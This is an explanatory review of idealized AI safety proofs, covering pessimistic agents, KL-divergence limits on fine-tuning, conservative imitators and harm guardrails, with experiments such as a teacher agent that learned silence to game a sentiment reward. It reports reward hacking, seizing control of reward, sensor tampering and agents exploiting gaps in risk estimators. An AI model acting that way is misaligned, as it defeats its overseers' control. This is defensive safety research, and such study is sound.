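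Designers could try to create a substitute by adding a training penalty for each internal unit that is active at a given step. This idea follows from the proof but is not a published method. Because training usually minimizes average error, the penalty would apply to every example, so a model that used more memory would incur it repeatedly rather than once. But the penalty would also apply to honest models. If it were 0.01 bits per prediction for each active unit, training would discard any detail of the room that needed one more unit and improved prediction by less than that. The number of active units is also a poor measure of memory, since the value of a single unit can encode many bits.

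The conservative imitator does not rely on a memory penalty, but it needs several plausible policies to compare, and a single network provides only one. Demski also objects that under rules of this kind, manipulative hypotheses can still determine when the system asks for help. For example, a self-driving car might stop to ask in the middle of an emergency swerve. Vanessa Kosoy replied that she would use such a system only to design a better one, not to drive cars. She expects some version of the rule to control manipulative predictions if the learner's inductive bias is good enough. But she said that models that break out of their assigned role, such as by exploiting hardware flaws, need a separate solution.

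### Why would a network predict a punishment it has never seen?

The Golden Handcuffs agent is cautious because its prior takes seriously a reward of $-L$ that never occurs. Ebtekar and Cohen's proof contains the exact requirement. If $P$ is the probability of endless punishment starting now, the agent's predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)P$. This is certain to trigger an override if

$$P \;\ge\; \frac{2}{L+1}$$

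For $L = 1{,}000$, the agent must assign a probability of about 1 in 500 to endless punishment whenever something sufficiently new happens, no matter how long its rewards have stayed between 0 and 1.

Ordinary training pushes a network in the opposite direction. Suppose the network outputs a probability for a reward of $-L$. Every training example shows some other reward, so each gradient step tends to lower that probability. After a million steps, a network that learned only from frequencies might put it at one in a million. At $L = 1{,}000$, this would reduce the predicted value by only about 0.001.

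The universal mixture also learns that punishment is rare in familiar situations, but it responds differently to new events. The training data contain many events that happened for the first time, all followed by ordinary rewards. A network can learn from this that new events are harmless. The universal mixture can learn this only up to a point, because its punishing variants keep a minimum share of the weight whatever the history.

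Designers could instead put the punishment into the training data. They could generate random punishing variants like those in the proof and train a network on their output, much as Grau-Moya and colleagues did with ordinary programs. A network that predicted these data perfectly would have learned to expect punishment after new events. Neither group proposes this, though Ebtekar and Cohen note that Xu and colleagues (2025) have trained pessimism into networks in a different context.

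The method's training data would lack the halting programs that random sampling almost never produces, so the network would have to generalize to them and get small probabilities about right. The designers would also have to keep later training on real rewards from erasing what the network had learned, since none of those rewards would be $-L$.

Standard training may remove another possible source of caution. Some programs stop producing output, so the universal mixture's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1. Ebtekar and Cohen mention that an agent could treat the missing probability as a chance of endless punishment, without any explicit reward of $-L$. But a network's output probabilities normally add up to exactly 1. Grau-Moya and colleagues chose a version of the universal prior with this property because it suits networks and is easier to sample from. They therefore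 trained only on the symbols that programs produced, and ignored the point at which a program stopped producing output. This is sensible for prediction, but it discards the missing probability that this version of the agent would need to be cautious.

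## What happened when the theory was tested on a language model?

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, using a reward that only roughly matches what they want. To limit the damage, many penalize the model for moving far from its base policy, usually an earlier version trained only to predict text. In the 2024 paper *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues proved that an idealized form of this safeguard can fail, then looked for signs of the failure in a real language model.

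### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty uses KL divergence, another name for relative entropy. For an agent's policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\beta$, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_{a} \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

where $a$ ranges over whole sequences of actions. This is the average amount of evidence that an observer would gain, from watching the agent, that the actions came from $\pi$ and not from $\beta$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the agent also receives observations, Cohen and colleagues take the largest value over everything it might observe.

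A limit on KL divergence is a serious constraint if the base policy is trustworthy. Suppose the base policy causes some outcome once in a thousand times. An agent that always causes it has a divergence of at least 6.9 nats. If the base policy never causes the outcome, any finite limit prevents the agent from causing it. A limit on total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event, is much weaker. With a total variation limit of 0.01, an agent could cause a catastrophe nearly 1% of the time even if the base policy never would.

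But the base policy only imitates the people whose behavior the designers trust. Training makes the divergence from those people to the imitator small, whereas safety requires a small divergence from the agent to the people. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a trusted coin always lands tails, and an imitator gives heads a probability of 1 in 1,000. The divergence from the trusted coin to the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted coin, because the agent sometimes produces heads, which the trusted coin never does.

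An agent that merely copied this imitator would rarely produce heads. An agent that maximizes reward has a reason to seek out such errors.

### What becomes cheap after something new

Theorem 1 concerns an ideal imitator, the Bayes mixture $\xi$ with the universal prior, which has learned from a record of trusted human actions. The agent tries to maximize a utility function $U$, such as total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose an unprecedented event $E$ has just happened, and $h$ is the history so far. For any target value $v$ below the best achievable, some policy $\pi$ has a value above $v$ and satisfies

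$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \xi) \;<\; K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(h)) + d \quad \text{bits}$$

$K$ is again the length of the shortest program, and $d$ is a constant that covers the code for searching through policies. If the designers' limit is higher than this sum, the best allowed policy earns more than $v$. In the settings that interest Cohen and colleagues, only unsafe behavior, such as seizing control of the reward, earns that much, so the limit doesn't keep the agent safe, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

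The proof adds the clause "once $E$ happens, search for a policy worth more than $v$ and follow it" to each model of the human, much as the pessimistic agent's proof adds a clause to each world-model. If the clause takes $\Delta$ bits, the altered models together still hold about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior when $E$ happens, for the same reason that event-penalizing models keep their share. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-value policy gives it, which limits the divergence to $\Delta$ bits. Keeping altered models in the posterior thus makes this imitator permissive, although it makes the pessimistic agent cautious.

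If the clause took 100 bits, for example, the policy would use about 69 nats. An agent with an allowance of 0.1 nats per token (a word or word fragment) would receive that much over about 700 tokens. It could also save its allowance by imitating people until a suitable event occurred.

The bound includes the term $K(v\,\xi(h))$ because the search needs a number to determine when to stop. Any $v$ close enough to the optimum will do, so the agent can use one with a short description. Specifying a number to within 1% takes about seven binary digits plus its order of magnitude. For a history with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, the order of magnitude takes about 20 bits, plus a few more to mark where it ends. By this estimate, which is not in the paper, the bound can grow with the history, but only logarithmically, so the paper is nearly right to describe it as independent of the amount of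 training data.

More training data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event in their proof is reaching a given step number. Reaching step $10^{100}$, for instance, is simple to describe and has never happened. An agent that runs for only a few years won't reach that step, so the practical danger depends on how often simple new events happen within its lifetime. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

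### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues had the agent play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral-8x7B, without fine-tuning, wrote the student's replies and served as the teacher's base policy. After each reply, a small classifier gave a score between 0 and 1 for how positive the student sounded, and the agent received this score as its reward. A conversation ended after 256 tokens.

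The agent used Mixtral's internal activations to adjust its next-token probabilities, and training changed only this adjustment. Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty per unit of divergence. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, a low penalty had little effect, and a penalty high enough to restrain the agent kept it from learning at all. So they set a fixed divergence budget for the whole conversation and built the limit into the network. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

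With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the classifier rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Silence takes few tokens, so the agents could collect this reward many times in one conversation. They also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more turns. The first few replies used most of the budget. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, Mixtral itself assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agents had too small a budget to change the spacing or make silence certain, but they still used almost all of it to move toward silence.

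Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without raising the budget, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Empty replies remained about as common with a budget of 10 nats and became more common with 20, because more of the conversation took place after the switch. This happened even though a lower allowance per token might be expected to make the teacher behave more like the base model. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the average per token.

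They also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of transcripts. The first percentage in each cell is for the agent named first. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

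### How much of the argument did it test?

Cohen and colleagues break their argument into four steps:

- An imitator must give some probability to actions that the people would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
- A reward-maximizing agent can exploit that probability.
- Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe.
- An imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behavior, above all in new situations.

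The researchers say the experiment supports every step of the argument except the claim that high-reward policies are simple. Silence probably earns the most reward available here, but that is not why it is simple. They also say current systems are "too weak to exhibit this theorized failure precisely".

Even this may slightly overstate what the experiment showed. It did not compare familiar situations with new ones, or simple behavior with complicated behavior that is equally rare in people, so it cannot show that simplicity or novelty kept the penalty for silence low.

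The claim that Mixtral overestimates silence also rests on a guess. An agent can make an outcome certain with 10 nats only if the base policy already gives that outcome a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations, especially after a remark such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent is probably more than 10 nats away from the process that produced Mixtral's training data.

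This reasoning works best if the agent is always silent, which the 10-nat agents were not. If an agent is silent in half of its conversations, the same conclusion requires that people are silent in fewer than about one in two billion. For an always-silent agent with a 20-nat budget, the threshold is one in 485 million. Mixtral may also have learned from blank forms and broken transcripts, so it could model its data accurately and still predict teachers' behavior poorly. The result therefore shows clearly that a modest budget allows strange behavior, but it is weaker evidence that errors in imitation are the cause.

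Mixtral was close to the state of the art when Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, but as of late 2026 it is about three years old and far behind current models. A better imitator might give silence a lower probability, but a stronger agent might find more harmful behavior that incurs an equally small penalty.

### Would a cautious imitator fix it?

Cohen and colleagues propose using the conservative imitator, which takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to an action, as the base policy. Call it $\nu_\alpha$, and let $\mu$ be the true policy of the trusted people. While $\mu$ remains among the plausible models, $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so

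$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \nu_\alpha) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$$

It follows directly that any policy within a given budget of the conservative imitator is also within that budget of the people (Theorem 4). An action that the people would never take exceeds any finite budget. The altered models in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer help the agent, because under this rule a model can only lower an action's probability.

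The difficulty is that this imitator assigns some probability to asking for help. If that probability is 0.1 at every token, an agent that always acts diverges from the imitator by at least 0.105 nats per token, or about 27 nats over 256 tokens, which is more than either budget in the experiment. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally calling a human when it declines.

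The researchers could not test this proposal, because nobody knows how to approximate the conservative imitator efficiently, and no leading language model is trained this way. They hope their paper will motivate a major industry effort to build one.

A reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues objected on the forum LessWrong that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. The reader argued that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if it took steps no human would have tried. Another reader replied that where past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. The objection is partly right, and the paper concedes that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

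Ebtekar and Cohen obtain a similar guarantee for the Golden Handcuffs agent without an imitator by applying its safety theorem to the event that someone takes an action no mentor would take. But describing this event requires describing the mentors. With Christiano's figure of a trillion bits for a model of a person, the penalty $L$ would have to exceed 2 to the power of a trillion, so the result is useful only for mentors that are short programs.

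A method that computers can already run also trusts only what several models agree on. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine $k$ models and assume that at least $s$ of them are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm draws an output from a random model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$ probabilities. If it rejects the output, it draws again, and after $R$ rejections it gives no answer. They prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the algorithm's risk of producing one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models.

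Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with three sources of images, one of which hid a credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would produce such an image a third of the time. Consensus sampling produced none for 30 prompts, and with $R = 4$ it answered every prompt. The test was small, and the researchers intended it only as a sanity check. The method may refuse far too often with long texts, because the overlap between two safe language models can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. They did not use the method as a base policy for reinforcement learning, so Theorem 4 remains untested.

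### Other evidence on KL penalties

Later experiments also found that KL penalties give limited protection. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models trained on a weak judge's scores, with either no penalty or one of four penalty strengths. A stronger judge found similar exploitation of the weak judge's flaws in every case. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader in 49.8% of cases under one prompt. A heavier penalty reduced the exploitation but kept the model's accuracy within three points of the untrained model's, removing most of the benefit of training.

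These results fit the warning that only a tight limit is safe, but they don't test the proposed cause. The base model may already have behaved this way fairly often, in which case even a perfect imitation of its data would have allowed the exploits.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes another way KL limits can fail, which is unrelated to imitation. Suppose a mistake in the reward function gives a reward of a million to an output that the base policy produces one time in a million. An agent that produces it one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 1,000, yet diverges from the base policy by only about 0.006 nats. A bounded reward prevents this failure but not the one in Theorem 1, where the utility already lies between 0 and 1.

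Some developers have dropped the penalty since Cohen and colleagues said that all cutting-edge language models used it. *DAPO* (2025) leaves it out when training models to reason at length, on the grounds that this training has to change the model a lot. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes other recent models trained without it. Theorem 1 doesn't apply to these models, but only because they lack the safeguard whose weakness it describes.

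Another option is to make the reward model pessimistic. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a model trained on pessimistic reward estimates performed well without any KL penalty, even though it moved far from its base policy. This is encouraging evidence for pessimism in general, but the method lacks the conservative imitator's guarantee.

### Do failures transfer better than guarantees?

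Cohen and colleagues accept that universal induction is an unrealistic learning algorithm, but they see it as a formal version of "unbelievably careful and open-minded probabilistic reasoning". They argue that any problem with it may also arise in real systems as those systems become more careful and open-minded.

*Unbounded analysis*, a page on the Alignment Forum, gives one reason to take an ideal agent's failures seriously. If nobody can solve a problem with unlimited computing power, nobody can solve it with less. An ideal agent's successes carry over less easily to agents with limited computing power. Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how exhaustive search could play perfect chess, but no computer beat the world champion in a match until 47 years later.

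That argument applies to proofs that no method can work, but Theorem 1 shows only that one ideal method fails. A practical method might differ from it in a way that avoids this failure. The conservative imitator avoids it even though it is equally idealized.

Theorem 1 therefore has premises that approximation can break, just as the safety proofs do. For example, its altered models have to search for a high-value policy. "Find the plan with the most reward" is a short instruction, but a program that carries it out quickly may be very long. If the imitator's class contained only fast programs, a good plan could require far more divergence than the theorem suggests. Behavior that is simple and easy to compute, such as saying nothing, would still require little divergence. That may be why the experiment produced silence rather than an ingenious plan, although Cohen and colleagues don't offer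 this explanation.

Keeping only a few hypotheses could also remove the failure. An imitator that used only its most probable (MAP) model would give no weight to the altered versions, because they are always less probable than the originals. The KL limit would then work as intended if the MAP model were the true human policy, but otherwise the agent could exploit the model's errors.

The theorem transfers no better than the guarantees do, but it needs much less support to serve as a warning. A safety guarantee has to hold in every situation it covers, so even a thousand uneventful runs would not rule out a rare catastrophe. One clear failure is enough to show that a KL limit is unreliable, and Theorem 1 suggests looking for simple behavior that is unlike the people's and adds little KL divergence after an initial switch. Cohen and colleagues found behavior of this kind in a handful of runs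 on two graphics processors. They have not shown that a language model would switch to long-term planning against its designers after a new event, which is the failure that makes the theorem alarming.

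## Can guarantees be proved for agents that can be run?

Nobody can run the ideal agents, but a designer could approximate one and keep adding computing power. For some versions of AIXI, the approximation eventually settles on the right answer. But a safety guarantee has to hold when the agent acts, and no program can determine at that point whether its answer has settled. Researchers have therefore proved guarantees for much smaller worlds, and have built pessimism into working systems without a full proof.

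### Does more computing time help?

Leike and Hutter treat limit computability as the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, because no program can converge to a quantity that lacks it. The universal prior's probability for a given sequence exceeds this requirement, since a program can approach the probability from below by running more and more candidate programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that produces the sequence. The estimate never falls, so it is always a lower bound.

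An agent's predictions lack this property. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such probabilities, and as both estimates rise, the ratio can rise or fall. Leike and Hutter classify these predictions as limit computable, but no program can approach them from one side only. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a version of the prior that leaves out every program that eventually stops producing output is not even limit computable.

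Designers also have no general way to calculate how long the computation must run to come within a given margin of the right answer. If a program could calculate this for any margin, they could run the computation for that long and read off the answer, so the quantity would be computable after all.

A theorem about the limit therefore does not guarantee that any single decision is safe. Suppose an approximate pessimistic agent has one second to choose each action. Every model it finds in that time predicts a good reward for some new action, so it acts. If it had run for another hour, a slow program would have finished reproducing the history and predicted a reward of zero for that action. The agent has already caused the event, even though the theorem about the ideal agent still holds.

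An agent can also be limit computable and dangerous. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a limit-computable agent that explores until its behavior becomes optimal on average over time. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that an agent guaranteed to learn the best policy in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including fatal ones.

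For a guarantee at a particular moment, it helps to know the direction of the approximation error. With stopping complexity, the measure of novelty behind the Golden Handcuffs agent, a search can miss a novel moment but cannot wrongly label a moment novel. Finding a short program that halts at exactly the present moment proves that the moment is novel, while finding none shows only that no such program halted in the time allowed. So a computable agent could reliably defer for events that it can check within a fixed time, but not for all simple events. Ebtekar and Cohen note that even a time-limited version would be very slow.

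### AIXItl

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter also describes a computable agent called AIXItl. Its name refers to a limit $t$ on computing time per action and a limit $l$ on program length. It works in two stages:

- Before it starts acting, it searches all proofs up to a fixed length. It admits a program only if it finds a proof that the program never overestimates the reward it will earn.
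- For each action, it runs every admitted program for up to $t$ steps. Each program proposes an action and estimates its own future reward, and AIXItl follows the one with the highest estimate.

The second stage takes time of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per action. If each program runs for a million steps and programs can be up to 100 bits long, that is about $10^{36}$ steps. Allowing programs of up to 1,000 bits, the length of 125 characters of text, would raise this to about $10^{307}$.

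AIXItl isn't safe, because it pursues reward just as AIXI does. But its estimates can be too low but never too high, which suggests a safer variant. The argument for this variant is not in the published work, though it uses only definitions from Hutter and from Cohen and Hutter. Each program estimates its worst-case value over the pessimistic agent's set of models, and the agent admits a program only with a proof that it never overestimates this value. If the event-penalizing model is in the set, a program whose next action causes the event has a worst-case value of zero, so its estimate cannot be positive. The agent calls the mentor unless some estimate is positive, so it avoids being the first to cause the event with the same probability as in the original theorem. It never has to compute which models are in the set.

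This agent would be as slow as AIXItl. It might also call its mentor forever, because it may be extremely hard to prove that every model in an uncomputable set predicts some reward.

The forum post *Take over my project* describes an abandoned attempt to show that computable planners have a reason to be pessimistic in any case. The post mentions notes "mostly proving (roughly)" that such a planner should first assume the worst about the universal prior, then switch to treating it as ordinary probabilities. One possible reason is that at any stage some programs have not yet produced their predictions, and the planner cannot know what they will predict.

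### A small world with an adviser

Giving up the universal class makes it possible to prove how fast an agent learns. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves such a result for worlds with traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can get. Suppose one of two actions gives a reward of 1 each time, while the other leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. If the agent can't tell which is which, no algorithm does well both in this world and in the one where the actions are swapped. Most earlier results assume that there are no traps or that the world resets after each episode. Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate an action to an adviser.

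The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each describes how the world moves between a finite number of states and how the adviser behaves. The agent knows the reward of every state. The adviser never enters a trap and always has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ of taking an action that is best in the long run.

From time to time, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If even one hypothesis rules the action out, the agent delegates. The conservative imitator similarly never takes an action to which a plausible policy gives zero probability. Kosoy's agent also removes hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, so it might remove the true one.

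Let $H$ be the agent's horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a share of the highest possible reward, is at most of order $H^{-1/4}$. With high probability, the number of delegations is of order $H^{1/4}$. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold. Low regret also implies that the agent is unlikely to fall into a serious trap early, because it would then lose a large share of the reward.

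The bound depends heavily on the number of hypotheses, $N$. For an agent with $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, it is

$$C\left(\frac{N^6 \ln N \,\left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + |\mathcal{A}|\right)(\bar{t}+1)}{H}\right)^{1/4}$$

where $C$ is an unspecified constant and $\bar{t}$ measures the cost of a mistake that the agent can recover from. Suppose that $C$ and $\bar{t}$ are both 1, and that there are ten actions, ten hypotheses and an adviser with $\epsilon = 0.1$. The bound then becomes informative only when the horizon exceeds about 90 million steps. With 1,000 hypotheses, it takes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ steps. The agent may learn much faster than this in practice.

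A computer can run this agent if the lists of states and hypotheses are short enough to go through one by one. But the designers have to choose its settings in advance for a particular horizon. The result also doesn't cover tampering with the reward signal, because the agent already knows the reward of every state.

### A limit on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) separates the safety check from the agent. A guardrail examines each action an agent proposes and blocks it if the probability of harm might be too high. The designers do not have to define harm explicitly, but they need a source of data about it, which the paper leaves to future work.

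The guardrail considers many theories, each of which predicts both the data and the probability of harm. It uses the conservative imitator's rule to decide which ones are plausible, so a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more theories. If the true theory $\tau^*$ has prior weight $w(\tau^*)$ and $\alpha < \delta\, w(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at every step and for every proposed action:

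$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*, h, a) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \text{ plausible}} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau, h, a)$$

As with the imitator, the true theory probably stays plausible forever. While it does, the highest prediction among the plausible theories is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

If the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the single theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm is eventually enough. Bengio and colleagues do not say how much data this takes, and they call the independence assumption unrealistic.

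The guardrail can also help prevent sensor tampering. Suppose one theory predicts whether harm occurs and another predicts whether a sensor records it. Their predictions match until the sensor fails, so data from before then cannot distinguish them. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail probably keeps both. If the first theory counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

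Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a slot machine with ten arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and the agent had to learn which of them raised the reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 choices each.

With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little and the agent often died. In between, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the predictions of all theories. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Over 25 actions at that limit, the chance of an explosion is about 93%. Designers therefore have to consider how the risks add up,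 as well as setting a correct limit for each action.

### What approximate inference does to the limit

The slot machine problem has few enough theories for exact calculation. For larger problems, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior and search for a cautious but plausible theory. They warn that approximating the set of plausible theories is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

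An incomplete search makes the guardrail err toward underestimating risk. Suppose three plausible theories give an action a 1%, 2% and 30% chance of harm, and the search misses the third. The guardrail then reports a limit of 2%. If it blocks only actions above 5%, it allows this one, although the true risk may be 30%. Designers can lower the threshold to allow for small errors in each prediction, but this does not make up for a missing theory.

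The agent may also find such gaps. If the network underestimates the harm of one dangerous action in 10,000, the guardrail will rarely fail on dangerous actions chosen at random. But an agent that learns which proposals get through could propose mainly the actions whose harm the network underestimates. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to make sure that the agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator.

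*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the idea for Scientist AI, Bengio's proposal for a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. Its guardrail estimates how much giving an answer would raise the log-odds of harm, compared with giving none. The log-odds of an event are the logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If an answer would raise the chance of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand, the log-odds rise by about 6.9. The guardrail withholds the answer if the predicted rise reaches a threshold, which the designers set conservatively to allow for estimation error.

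The design also limits the total rise over a whole sequence of answers, because small increases add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1, the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000. Even to set a conservative threshold, the designers still need to know roughly how large the predictor's errors are, including in situations unlike its training data.

### A pessimistic agent in a small grid

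A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where new collaborators work on research projects, built a simplified pessimistic agent with Michael Cohen as mentor. The agent uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state without building a world-model. It keeps a probability distribution over each action's future reward instead of a single estimate, and values the action at a low quantile of that distribution. If it uses the 10% quantile, for example, it estimates a 90% chance that the reward will exceed that value.

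The team tested it in a small grid surrounded by cliffs, where stepping off the edge meant zero reward forever. The agent learned from a mentor who acted randomly but safely. It never fell off, and it eventually earned more than the mentor and stopped asking for help. This shows that the mechanism can work in a world small enough to represent in a table.

The test doesn't show that the agent avoids unprecedented events in general. An agent that uses a table of states and actions treats an action as new only if it hasn't tried that action in the current state. It would miss a danger that depends on earlier steps, unless the state records them. The quantile also replaces $1-\beta$ in the original agent. At the 10% quantile, a warning has no effect if the agent gives it only a millionth of its belief. Both limits follow from the method, though the team's summary does not discuss them.

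The project's code page, *Pessimistic Agents*, lists the table-based version as finished and a neural-network version as work in progress. The team had put a faithful version of the Bayesian agent on hold.

### Pessimism in a language model

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* applies pessimism to a larger system. The usual method trains a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then trains a language model to get high scores from it. The new method adjusts the reward model before training the language model. For each text, the researchers sample 64 summaries and take the one that the reward model rates highest. They then lower its rating relative to ordinary summaries, while keeping the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. As a result, the reward model learns to give low scores where the data are inconclusive.

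This resembles taking the worst case among plausible models, but it produces a single reward model that has to be pessimistic about everything at once. The researchers tested it on language models with a billion parameters, using a larger language model to judge how often the trained model's summaries were better than ones written by people.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
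|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the KL penalty, pessimism prevented a collapse in quality. But its best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model's best with the penalty, so the main finding is that pessimism can replace the penalty in this task.

The paper also proves a guarantee for choosing the best of several samples. It assumes the true reward is among the reward models the network can represent. With enough human comparisons, choosing by the pessimistic model gives nearly as much true reward as choosing by any other reward model in the class, provided the data cover the answers that model would choose. The guarantee is about average quality, which a disaster that occurs once in a million answers barely changes, so it does not replace the pessimistic agent's guarantee about unprecedented events. *From Curiosity to Caution*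 (2026) also uses pessimism to keep this kind of selection from exploiting errors in a reward model.

### How accurate would a computable Golden Handcuffs agent have to be?

Ebtekar and Cohen leave computable versions of their agent to future work. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) addresses part of the problem by studying agents that rely on a learned predictor. These agents are difficult to analyze because their actions determine which predictions matter.

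A predictor may have a small average error over many environments and still do badly in one of them. If an environment has weight $w$ in the mixture, the predictor's error there can be up to $1/w$ times the average. For an environment with weight $2^{-100}$, even an average error of one in a billion guarantees nothing. The paper proves that a universal mixture cannot avoid a penalty of this kind in infinitely many computable environments, and that using a computable predictor does not remove it. The penalty disappears if the environments are indistinguishable throughout the relevant histories.

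The paper also derives safety margins that preserve an agent's decisions about when to defer to a mentor. If the Golden Handcuffs agent's predicted value were always within $e$ of the ideal one, the agent could apply such a margin by deferring whenever its prediction was $-1 + e$ or lower. It would then defer whenever the ideal agent would. But the value never exceeds 1, so the agent would always defer if $e$ were 2 or more. With a penalty of $L = 1{,}000$, an error of 0.002 in the probability of endless punishment is enough to shift the value by 2.

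Rare situations, including new events, make this harder. If one kind of history makes up one in 10,000 cases, the error on those histories could be 0.002 even when the average error is 0.0000002.

The paper gives a counterexample in which even correct decisions about deferring do not ensure that the agent avoids an event. This can happen if the ideal agent carries on because one action is good, and the approximate agent also carries on but chooses a forbidden action. The paper leaves open whether trained agents meet its assumptions.

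### Do idealized proofs help or mislead?

One argument for idealized proofs is that researchers can analyze a precisely defined algorithm even if no computer can run it, whereas nobody can prove anything about "future AI" in general. Ebtekar and Cohen add that theory can help researchers identify possible failures and predict whether a good experimental result will generalize. Kosoy's work on traps supports this. An agent that explores at random may do well in every test without traps, but theory shows that such agents eventually enter every trap they encounter.

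The proofs have also led to designs that people can run. The AI Safety Camp team started from the pessimistic agent, and Bengio and colleagues based their guardrail on the conservative imitator's rule. In *Safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen defends the approach against the worry that a pessimistic agent would never act because it could always imagine a disaster. He argues that experience forces the agent to accept that some courses of action are fine, and he cites the proof that it eventually matches its mentor.

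That proof does not show how useful the agent would be. In a forum post about his work with Hutter, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started to act, and that he was unsure how useful it would be at high levels of pessimism. The slot-machine test raises the same concern. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 99% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00001, and the theorem guarantees nothing when $\alpha$ is above about 0.001. The guardrail was extremely conservative when $\alpha$ was close to zero, so the settings that let the agent do useful work may have had little or no guarantee.

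The argument that such proofs give false comfort rests on this gap. Developers may keep describing a system in the theorem's terms after approximation has broken the theorem's premises. For example, the code page for the pessimistic agents describes them as offering guarantees against causing unprecedented events, but its finished implementation is the table-based one. A guardrail that reports a 2% limit on harm creates a similar risk, because the number looks the same even if the search missed a theory.

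This danger is a good reason not to cite an idealized theorem as evidence that a particular system is safe, but the theorem can still help with design. Designers can use its proof to identify what an approximation must preserve, then test whether it does. With the slot machine, researchers could calculate the exact limit on harm from all 1,024 theories and count how often a trained network outputs a lower limit.
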